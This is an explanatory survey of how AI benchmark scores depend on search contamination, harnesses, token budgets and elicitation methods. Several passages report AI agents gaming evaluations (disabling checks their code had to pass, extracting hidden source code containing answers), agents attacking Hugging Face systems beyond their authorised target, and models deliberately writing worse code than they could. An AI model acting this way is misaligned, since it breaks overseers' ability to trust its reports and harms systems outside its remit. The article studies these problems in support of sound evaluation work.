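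If we read the drop as 15 percentage points on 3.4 percent of the questions, the overall exam score falls by only about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that even small differences matter at the frontier, where a one percent change can alter the ranking. They also worry that testers can't trust an online model's score as they would an offline model's.

Further reruns limited which parts of the web the agents could search. Without any search, the Sonar Deep Research agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to roughly a third. Blocking only Hugging Face lowered it much less. When the agents could use only pages from before a benchmark's release, they scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA than with the full web, but still well above their scores without search. Most of the benefit of search therefore seems not to have come from copies of the questions posted after release.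 However, the date filter relied on page metadata, which can be missing, so it may have let some later pages through.

The rates are probably too low, because the address check missed copies on other sites. They are also specific to the agents tested. Han and colleagues found that Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a link to Hugging Face, possibly because their tools couldn't read its dataset previews.

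### How much does a leak change the score?

A suspicious address doesn't prove that the agent saw an answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three grades of leak:

1. The search results include an address associated with a benchmark or an exam site.
2. The agent retrieves the wording of the question or its source, but not the answer.
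3. The agent retrieves the question with its answer.

Researchers ran an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six medical benchmarks and used another language model to check whether the retrieved text revealed the answer. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Their counts imply rates of about 1 to 8 percent on the other five benchmarks.

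When the agent found the answer, its accuracy at the next step rose from 8 to 90 percent on MedQA's licensing questions and from 19 to 79 percent on MedMCQA. The starting figures are low partly because a step with no tentative answer counted as wrong. Some websites listed the options in a different order, which could lead the agent to pick the wrong option at first, as we might expect if it was copying. Retrieving the question without the answer didn't consistently help.

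Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4 percent, but this figure is less certain. It seems to come from 149 biomedical questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8 percent on all of them and 20.8 percent on those where no suspicious address appeared. It found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points. The comparison also assumes that questions with and without a suspicious address were equally hard. On MedMCQA, the agent did better on the questions with no suspicious address than it did overall, so the same calculation would suggest that leaks had lowered its score.

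A high leak rate may also have little effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99 percent with search and 97 percent without it, so it could evidently have answered nearly all of them anyway. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search mainly curated sources, had no leaks on MedQA, but its leak rate was 78 percent on a benchmark made from articles in PubMed, a database of medical research.

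Some studies measure only whether a benchmark's answers can be found online. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and found the correct answer in the results for 25.3 percent. An answer of one or two words can appear on a page by coincidence, and the rate fell to 13.8 percent when a good part of the question's wording had to appear too. *Agent2World* (2025) describes an agent that searches the web while building simulated environments. It checked 50 cases and found no ten-word sequence from a reference solution in anything the agent had retrieved, though this check would miss a solution in different words.

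### Success on a search test without search

The opposite mistake is to credit the context with an answer that the model already had. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions that are supposed to require long web searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested several models on these questions without any tools, giving each model four tries per question. The best model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5 percent of the questions correctly at least once. A high score on BrowseComp can therefore come partly from what a model learned in training.

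The researchers then restored search but removed every document that supported the correct answer, leaving only irrelevant or misleading ones. MiniMax M2.5's score fell to 8.0 percent, and the average for six models fell from 26.1 to 6.2 percent. The models did worse with useless search results than with none, so they weren't using the option to ignore a text, which Xu and colleagues include in their measure. The researchers conclude that the agents mostly use search to confirm their own guesses. Another possible explanation is that the agents withheld answers they couldn't support, which would sometimes be sensible but would lower their scores.

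To test search itself, researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about as much effort for both sets. The new questions also reduce the risk of leaked answers, but only until copies of them spread or later models learn the facts.

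### When an agent breaks the rules of a test

The agents discussed so far used a search tool that the tester had given them. Agents that can run code have other ways to get a good score. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe "grader gaming", in which a model exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. They searched the logs of tests by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, and found models that had switched off the checks their code was supposed to pass. Cheating accounted for well under 1 percent of the logs on most of the benchmarks they list, but 4.8 percent on one internal cybersecurity benchmark. They treat these figures as lower bounds.

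METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, but cheating made the result almost impossible to interpret. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this horizon is how long people would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time, not how long the agent itself can run.

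METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task rules out. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the rule assumes |
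|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Hidden material is outside the permitted context, and using it counts against the model |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Hidden material is outside the permitted context, and a run that used it is no evidence either way |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Whatever the model can reach, it may use |

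METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This keeps the test tied to the intended task, but it may underestimate the model's capability, since the model might have been able to solve some of these tasks without cheating.

Discarding the runs avoids that assumption, but it is safe only if the remaining runs are representative. Here they weren't, because METR had no data left for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Harding and Sharadin's protocol has the same problem when a model attempts only easy questions.

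Counting the runs as successes changes the task from writing the software to getting a passing score by any available means. A security team might want to know how well a model can do that, but a horizon in hours of software work would be a poor way to express it.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The choice of rule also affects comparisons with other models. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, published by Transformer, puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

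Clearer instructions might have produced fewer cheating runs. METR believes that how often a model cheats can depend on the harness's prompts and the wording of the task, as well as on the model's own propensities. If the instructions don't make clear what is permitted, a tester can't easily tell whether a model ignored the limits or misunderstood them.

OpenAI has since tested that propensity separately. In July 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, and OpenAI used the incident to design a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0 percent of the time. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the announcement doesn't give the number of runs.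 The zero rate is evidence that Astra tends to stay within the limits set in this test, but it doesn't show that Astra is unable to exceed them or that it would stay within the limits set in a different test.

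## How much do scores change with the harness and the budget?

A factorising program helps a model by doing part of the task for it. A harness can also change a score without adding anything specific to the task, because it controls how much the model can still read of its earlier work. The clearest measurements of this effect come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games.

The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the benchmark. A model receives a turn-based game on a grid, without instructions, and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. Anyone can play the 25 games in the public set. For official scores, ARC Prize uses a "Semi-Private" set, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies whose models it tests.

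### What each harness keeps

A game can last hundreds of turns, and every turn adds another grid to the text, so the harness needs a way to handle a history that becomes too long. It also has to either keep or delete the private reasoning a model produces before each action.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the model's reasoning, which is hidden from ARC Prize, between requests and compacts long sessions.

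Suppose a model playing a made-up game works out that a blue tile opens a door only when the player carries a key. With the Standard harness, it has to write this rule in its notes. If it writes only "door opened", it may have to discover the rule again at the next door. With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning that led to the rule is still available, at least until compaction replaces it with something shorter.

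### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI had already tried such changes on GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that the official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. The harness kept Sol's past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

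OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning from turn to turn and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. According to OpenAI, Sol no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn. OpenAI says these settings match how it trains its models and runs them in its own products. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

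OpenAI ran this test itself, on public games, and had an interest in a higher score. It also didn't report a separate score for each setting, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, the weights and the games were the same in both runs, so the 25-point rise came from how the harness handled the model's past work.

### Astra with both harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested Astra on the Semi-Private set with both harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the score and cost of each run, with costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

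| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

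The best result with the Standard harness was 62.7 percent, for about $26,000, and the best with the Provider Adapter was 99.9 percent, for about $19,000. These two results come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the Provider Adapter raised the score by between 36 points (at max) and 80 points (at low).

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness but very little with the Provider Adapter, where all six scores are within about three points of each other. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. If "none" means that Astra produces no hidden reasoning, keeping that reasoning can't explain the gain at that setting, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses would have to.

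With both harnesses, the run at maximum effort per move had the lowest total cost, perhaps because Astra needed fewer moves or repeated less work. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens and finished about 3.66 times as fast.

Small differences in the table mean little because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. Chance may also explain part of the odd dip at low effort. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but all twelve of these runs cost more, so strictly enforcing the limit would have left no complete results.

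### Why 99.9 percent can't be compared with 7.8 percent

When Astra came out, many reports compared its score of 99.9 percent with Sol's official score of 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

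| Model and tasks | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Semi-Private set | 7.8% | Not reported by OpenAI or ARC Prize in these posts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test |
| GPT-6 Astra, Semi-Private set | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Both the model and the harness changed between the 7.8 and 99.9 percent scores. To compare the models, we have to use the same tasks and the same harness. The scores are then 7.8 and 62.7 percent, still a rise of about 55 points.

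We can't make the same comparison with the Provider Adapter, because the table has no Semi-Private score for Sol in that column. The public games suggest that Sol would have gained a lot but stayed far below Astra. If so, neither the new model nor the new harness was enough on its own for a score near 100 percent.

### A claim of 99.95 percent

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger effect. Strands Agents is an open-source toolkit for building agents. Its developers ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with it and compared the result with the model's verified score of 30.16 percent.

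Their harness saves the current board in one file and the history of the game in another. Opus 5 can search the history, write and run programs, and put its next moves in a third file for the harness to carry out. It doesn't have to fit the whole history in its context window, just as the model in the accounts test didn't have to read the whole spreadsheet. It wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

These tasks were probably the public games, because their number matches the 25 that Karten's *Continual Harness* gives for the public set. The official 30.16 percent comes from the Semi-Private set, so the two scores probably differ in their tasks as well as in the harness. ARC Prize says the public games are harder, so easier tasks probably don't explain the gain. But anyone can access the public games, so developers can adapt a harness to them, and a model may have seen material about them in training.

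Strands Agents doesn't mention any verification by ARC Prize. The result isn't on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* either, and even the ARC-AGI-3 scores listed there are self-reported. The Strands code is public, so other people can repeat the test. For now, the result is self-reported and comes from a model with programming tools, on what appears to be the public set.

Other entries on the community leaderboard also show that access to tools doesn't guarantee a high score. OpenClaw, a harness with memory and code execution, scored 5.2 percent for $2,912. Another harness, in which an agent builds and checks a Python model of each game, scored 99.0 percent for $400. The leaderboard doesn't list which models these entries used, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the harnesses.

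A harness may also contain people's knowledge of particular games. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0 percent on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize originally excluded custom harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the people who designed the harness.

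Since the Astra results, ARC Prize has included both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses in its testing policy, with a label on every score. By default it still doesn't let models run code, so a harness like the one from Strands Agents would fit neither category.

### When a specialised harness makes no difference

In February 2026, METR tested whether a harness designed for a particular model always does much better than a general one, as the ARC-AGI-3 results might suggest. It used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which their developers had optimised for their own models. METR compared the agents' 50% time horizons, the measure it later tried to estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

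METR's own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, are general-purpose. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, before each action, one sub-agent gives advice, several propose actions and several others rate the proposals. METR compared Claude Code against ReAct using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex against Triframe using GPT-5.

To estimate the uncertainty, METR used a bootstrap, which recalculates a result many times on random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of the resamples (50.7 percent). Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, which favors Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

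The token limit could have lowered the specialised harnesses' scores. Opus 4.5 originally had 8 million tokens, and its score with Claude Code was still rising near that limit. METR therefore repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, but the estimated time horizon barely changed.

METR suggests that these products did no better because they are meant for people who check the agent's work as it goes. With Codex, GPT-5 often finished by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 sometimes followed a plan to the end and submitted a poor solution instead of trying another approach. METR also acknowledges that its adaptation of both products was rough, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better.

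METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, and that GPT-5 did better with Triframe. The comparison therefore measured each specialised product against what was probably the better of METR's two harnesses for that model, so it doesn't show that all harnesses are equally good.

### A controlled comparison on GAIA

GAIA is a benchmark that tests general assistants on questions that can require web searches, calculations and reading files. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three harnesses on 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next. The study planned three attempts at each question for every pairing of model and harness. Of these 6,255 attempts, 5,907 finished without a technical error. Reasoning mode was off for every model.

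The harnesses were:

- ReAct
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the same model plays three roles: it makes a plan, carries it out with tools, and reviews the answer
- Planner-then-Executor, in which the model writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

Starace registered four hypotheses before collecting the data. One was that the harness would change at least one model's accuracy on Level 1 by 10 points or more. This held for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose accuracy differed by 23 points between its best and worst harness (95 percent interval 16 to 36).

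Most models had larger gaps on Level 2. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on that level, leaving out attempts affected by a fault in Anthropic's web-fetching service. The last column shows the gap if those attempts count as failures.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-Executor | Gap, with 95% interval | Gap with faulty attempts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
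| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 (17.4 to 35.8) | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 (12.6 to 33.2) | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 (21.3 to 35.7) | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 (9.7 to 24.0) | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 (1.9 to 13.2) | 5.8 |

The choice of harness can change which model appears better. With ReAct, GPT-5.5 is about 20 points ahead of Opus 4.7, but with Planner-Actor-Rater, Opus 4.7 is about 6 points ahead. But if the faulty attempts count as failures, GPT-5.5 stays ahead with all three harnesses.

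The results didn't support Starace's second hypothesis, that the harness would matter less for more capable models. At Level 2, Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, had the largest gap in the table. At Level 1, with the faulty attempts left out, the gap did shrink from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus.

The third hypothesis was that Planner-Actor-Rater would beat ReAct on the harder questions but not on the easier ones. At Level 2 it clearly beat ReAct for the Anthropic models, but its advantage for Gemini and GPT-5.5 was too small to distinguish from chance. The fourth was that planning first would help with questions that came with documents. Starace found no reliable support for this, but only 16 questions came with documents. Haiku failed most of them with Planner-then-Executor, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 questions among them correctly with ReAct.

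The harnesses differed in their tools as well as their loops, so the 28-point gap for Opus doesn't isolate the effect of the loop. ReAct came with a web browser, whereas the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Opus scored almost the same with those two, so much of the gap may be due to the tools. But Haiku's scores with the same two harnesses differed by 26 points, which shows that the loop can matter too.

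The intervals in the table also need some care, because the gap between the best and worst of three scores can't be negative and chance alone will usually make it positive. GPT-5.5's interval stays above zero, but Starace found no clear difference between any two harnesses for that model. For Haiku and Opus, at least one difference between two harnesses was far larger than chance would explain.

Other studies report effects of a similar size. Starace cites an earlier comparison in which better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a coding benchmark from 33 to 62.2 percent. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed a public leaderboard of agents, think the harness sometimes matters nearly as much as the model. Rankings may be more stable than scores. Starace also cites a study of 33 harnesses in which the order of the agents stayed much the same even when their scores were hard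 to predict.

### Small average effects on safety scores

Safety tests produced a different result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) collected 62,808 responses from six models and analysed 60,112 after exclusions. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three harnesses.

ReAct lowered the average score by 0.8 points, and so did a harness in which a second model call criticised the first answer. Gringras had decided in advance to treat scores within 2 points of each other as equivalent. The third harness, map-reduce, splits a question into smaller ones, sends these to separate model calls and combines the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points (95 percent interval: 6.4 to 8.1).

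Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, but the map-reduce harness usually removed the answer options when it split the question. This changed the format of the test, because the separate calls answered an open question and only the final step received the options.

Gringras therefore compared the two formats on the same items. Scores were higher with open questions than with multiple choice by 4.8 points on the bias test and 19.6 points on the sycophancy test, but lower by 9.2 points on a general-knowledge test. These differences include any effect of the change in scoring, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open ones.

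When Gringras kept the format the same and gave every call the whole question, the harness made almost no difference. In multiple-choice form, 772 of 1,100 answers were successful both with and without it. For open questions, 837 were successful with the harness and 843 without it.

These averages hide large differences between models. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy test fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8, which averages to a rise of only 1 point.

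The tasks may explain why ReAct had so little effect. A model could read each question in full and answer it without looking anything up. The harness offered only a calculator, a search of the prompt and a scratchpad, and the models used a tool in about a quarter of the runs. GAIA questions, by contrast, often require a model to find something on the web.

### How much does a larger budget help?

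The harness determines what a model can do with its tokens, and the budget limits how many it can use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual, and also used data for ten models from two cybersecurity tests.

Their harness compacted the session when it exceeded 130,000 tokens and let the model submit up to 999 answers. To prevent endless repetition, it stopped a run after three consecutive answers that meant the same thing. After each submission, the harness reported whether the answer was correct in one condition, and only that the answer had been saved in the other. In both, a run counted as a success if any submission was correct.

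The table shows average gains in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers split the same total budget across ten separate attempts instead of using it all on one.

| Benchmark | Usual and larger token budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submission | Gain from ten separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
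| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

We can't add the gains in a row, because some successes may be counted in more than one column. The first two gains from larger budgets are also uncertain. FrontierMath had only twelve problems, so one more solution would raise a score by more than eight points.

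A larger budget can produce only a small gain because the usual budget was already large. This probably explains the small gains on the two programming benchmarks. The budget for SWE-Bench Pro less than doubled, while the budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew almost eightyfold.

HealthBench scores barely rose when the token budget was increased 600-fold, even though the starting budget was small. The researchers suggest that the questions may depend mainly on knowledge, that the grading may leave little room for higher scores, or that the harness may not suit the task. Repeated submission did raise scores, but most of that gain came within the first three submissions, which a model may have made before reaching even the usual limit of 16,000 tokens. The columns also use different measures. The budget column reports HealthBench's own points, while the other two report how many answers passed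 a threshold.

Telling the model whether it was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, repeated submission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

### Why repeated attempts need a checker

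If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For a made-up example, suppose a model solves a problem in 20 percent of its attempts:

| Attempts | Chance that all fail | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.8⁵ = 0.33 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 | 89% |

A user who receives ten answers, can't tell which is right and picks one at random has a 20 percent chance of success, not 89 percent. Taking the most common answer can do better, but only if the correct answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one.

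A program that accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one would let us reach the full 89 percent. Suppose instead that the program accepts every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 20 percent chance of producing a correct answer that passes and an 8 percent chance of producing a wrong one that passes. The first answer to pass is correct with probability 0.20 / 0.28, or about 71 percent. More attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but they can't raise the chance of ending up with a correct one above 71 percent.

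McFadyen and colleagues found evidence of this problem in the condition without feedback. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models sometimes gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models kept their correct solutions.

The formula can also mislead if we apply it to an average. Suppose a model scores 20 percent on a benchmark because it always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the others. Ten attempts at each problem will still give 20 percent. They would give 89 percent only if the model had a 20 percent chance on every problem.

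Attempts within one session usually aren't independent either, since the model can see what it tried before. This may help it find a new approach or lead it to repeat itself. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, over 90 percent of the unsolved runs ended because the model kept giving similar answers.

Starting again can avoid this, but with a fixed budget each attempt gets fewer tokens, which may lower *p*. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A hard proof may need a long session, while a question with a short answer often benefits more from a fresh start.

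### Limits on time and hardware

Some benchmarks limit time instead of tokens, so the score depends on the speed of the computers. McFadyen and colleagues estimate from their own runs that a 3.3-hour limit on TerminalBench allows about 7.3 million tokens. On a server half as fast, the same limit would allow about half as many tokens, and the score could fall even though the model hadn't changed.

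Technical limits can also end a run early. McFadyen and colleagues repeated every run in which a single call to the model took longer than 90 minutes, so that slow responses wouldn't count as failures. ARC Prize sometimes can't complete a test because requests keep timing out, which happens more often at higher reasoning levels. On its leaderboard, it marks tasks as incorrect if a model couldn't produce a full set of outputs.

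Hardware might affect coding tasks in another way, because an agent has to run the programs it writes. A correct program could fail if the test machine had too little memory. Neither McFadyen and colleagues nor METR varied the machines' memory or processors, so their results don't show how much such limits change a coding score.

### When does context matter most?

Changing the harness matters most when it gives the model something it needs and would otherwise lack. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to use what it learned on earlier turns, so deleting its reasoning lowers its score a lot. In Gringras's safety tests, the question usually contained everything the model needed, and the harness mattered mainly when it removed part of the question. METR's simple harnesses already let the agents write code, run it and see the results, which may be why Claude Code and Codex brought no clear improvement.

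More tokens help most when a model runs out while still making progress. In one of the cybersecurity tests, all ten models were still improving near the limit of 50 million tokens per task. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets, because they solved harder problems and did so more reliably. A test with a small budget could therefore miss much of the progress from one model to the next. The newer models gained less from restarting several times, because they often made better use of one long attempt.

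Starace offers two explanations for Opus's large gap at Level 2. A more capable model may lose more when a poor harness prevents it from using its abilities. Or Opus may have had so little room to improve on the easier questions that no harness could make a large difference there. The GAIA data are consistent with both explanations. If the second is right, a harness that makes no difference on an easy benchmark may still matter a great deal on a harder one.

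## How can evaluators tell that they have found what a model can do?

An evaluator might give a model the same task with twenty different prompts in each of three harnesses and see it fail every time. A colleague then writes another prompt, and the model succeeds in nine attempts out of ten. If that prompt is within the rules and doesn't contain the answer, the model can do the task. The earlier failures show only that those sixty combinations of prompt and harness don't work.

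Harding and Sharadin's protocol has the same asymmetry. One set of conditions is enough for a positive verdict, but a negative verdict covers every set, including those nobody tried.

Repeating a test in one context improves the estimate of the model's success rate in that context only. If 100 independent attempts with one prompt all fail, we can be about 95 percent confident that the success rate with that prompt is below 3 percent, because a model with a 3 percent success rate would fail 100 times in a row with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent. Another thousand failures would lower the limit for that prompt, but a different prompt might still work.

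*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would lead it to do so. In a test of translating French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary isn't. If a reasonable prompt would work but the evaluator doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from that evaluator.

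### The definitions from 2021

An early definition of this kind appears in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, which is older than the coding agent of the same name. The paper counts a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is latent. Either of two conditions is enough:

- People can get the model to perform the task by prompting it, by fine-tuning it (training it further) on much less data than its original training used, or by another technique that draws on what is already in the model.
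- The model is capable of some other task that it couldn't do without doing this one.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that meets neither may still have the capability.

The researchers used the definition to test whether Codex wrote worse code than it could. They gave it 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the difference was larger for larger models. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers concluded that Codex could have done better after the buggy examples, because it did better after the correct ones. They also considered whether the buggy examples were such unusual input that Codex couldn't write good code after reading them, but they thought this unlikely to explain much, since its training data contained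 plenty of poor code.

Beth Barnes, who contributed to the definition, repeated it in a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety. Comments on the post exposed two weaknesses in the definition. One participant admitted they had no precise definition of "minimal" fine-tuning, the kind that reveals what a model already knew without adding knowledge. Another objected that the second condition is hard to apply from outside, because a model might do the larger task without doing the smaller one. This second participant thought that if prompting and fine-tuning failed, that was some evidence that the model couldn't do the task, but that it was hard to be very confident.

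### METR's procedure

In March 2024, METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out harmful tasks without human help. It was meant to take a small team about a month and cost a few million dollars. The main steps are:

1. Divide the tasks into a development set and a test set. METR suggests its public tasks for development and its unpublished tasks for the test.
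2. Improve the model's performance on the development tasks through fine-tuning, prompting and changes to the harness.
3. Run the result on the test tasks. The token budget should be worth at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task.
4. Read the transcripts of runs that didn't get full marks, and find out why.
5. Combine the results into one score.
6. Adjust the score for improvements that might come later, and compare it with a safety threshold.

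Evaluators have done enough in step 2 if another team couldn't "rapidly and predictably" get a better result on the test tasks. Asking whether another team could do so can also help with the failures in step 4. METR wants evaluators to check that a failure didn't come from the task, the scoring, the infrastructure or the harness. The failures in this table are invented.

| What the transcript shows | Could another team fix it quickly? | What to do |
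|---|---|---|
| The scoring program rejects a correct answer because of an extra space | Yes | Repair the scoring |
| The model writes tool calls in the wrong format | Yes, probably with a clearer instruction | Return to the development tasks and improve the prompt |
| The model runs out of tokens while still making progress | Probably | Allow more tokens, or add a margin to the score |
| The model adopts a wrong theory of the problem and never checks it | Not predictably | Count a failure |

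The last row is the hardest to judge, because a better harness might have made the model check its theory. Evaluators can also overestimate a model's capabilities if they wrongly treat some failures as spurious, according to METR's *autonomy evals guide*.

To calculate the score, METR groups tasks by how long they take a person. Level 0 contains tasks of one to four minutes, level 1 contains tasks of four to sixteen minutes, and the limits quadruple with each further level. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds up the averages to get *L*, and converts *L* into hours using the formula *H* = 4^*L* / 60. In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100, 94, 80, 50 and 10 percent of the tasks at the first five levels and on none at higher levels. *L* is then 3.34 and *H* is about 1.7 hours.

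METR thought a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, which it defined as more than 0.1 percent, even if the developer later used four times as much training compute.

METR called the protocol version 0.1 and planned to update it. By 2026 it was reporting the 50% time horizon, which it calculates differently. Its test of GPT-5.6 Sol also showed that runs in which the model cheated could appear as successes, which evaluators would miss if they read only the transcripts of failed runs.

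### How large should the margin be?

Evaluators can only guess how much later techniques will add to a score, but past gains give some idea. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques that people apply after a model's original training. It compares them by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* does as well with the technique as a model trained with compute *C*′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′ / *C*.

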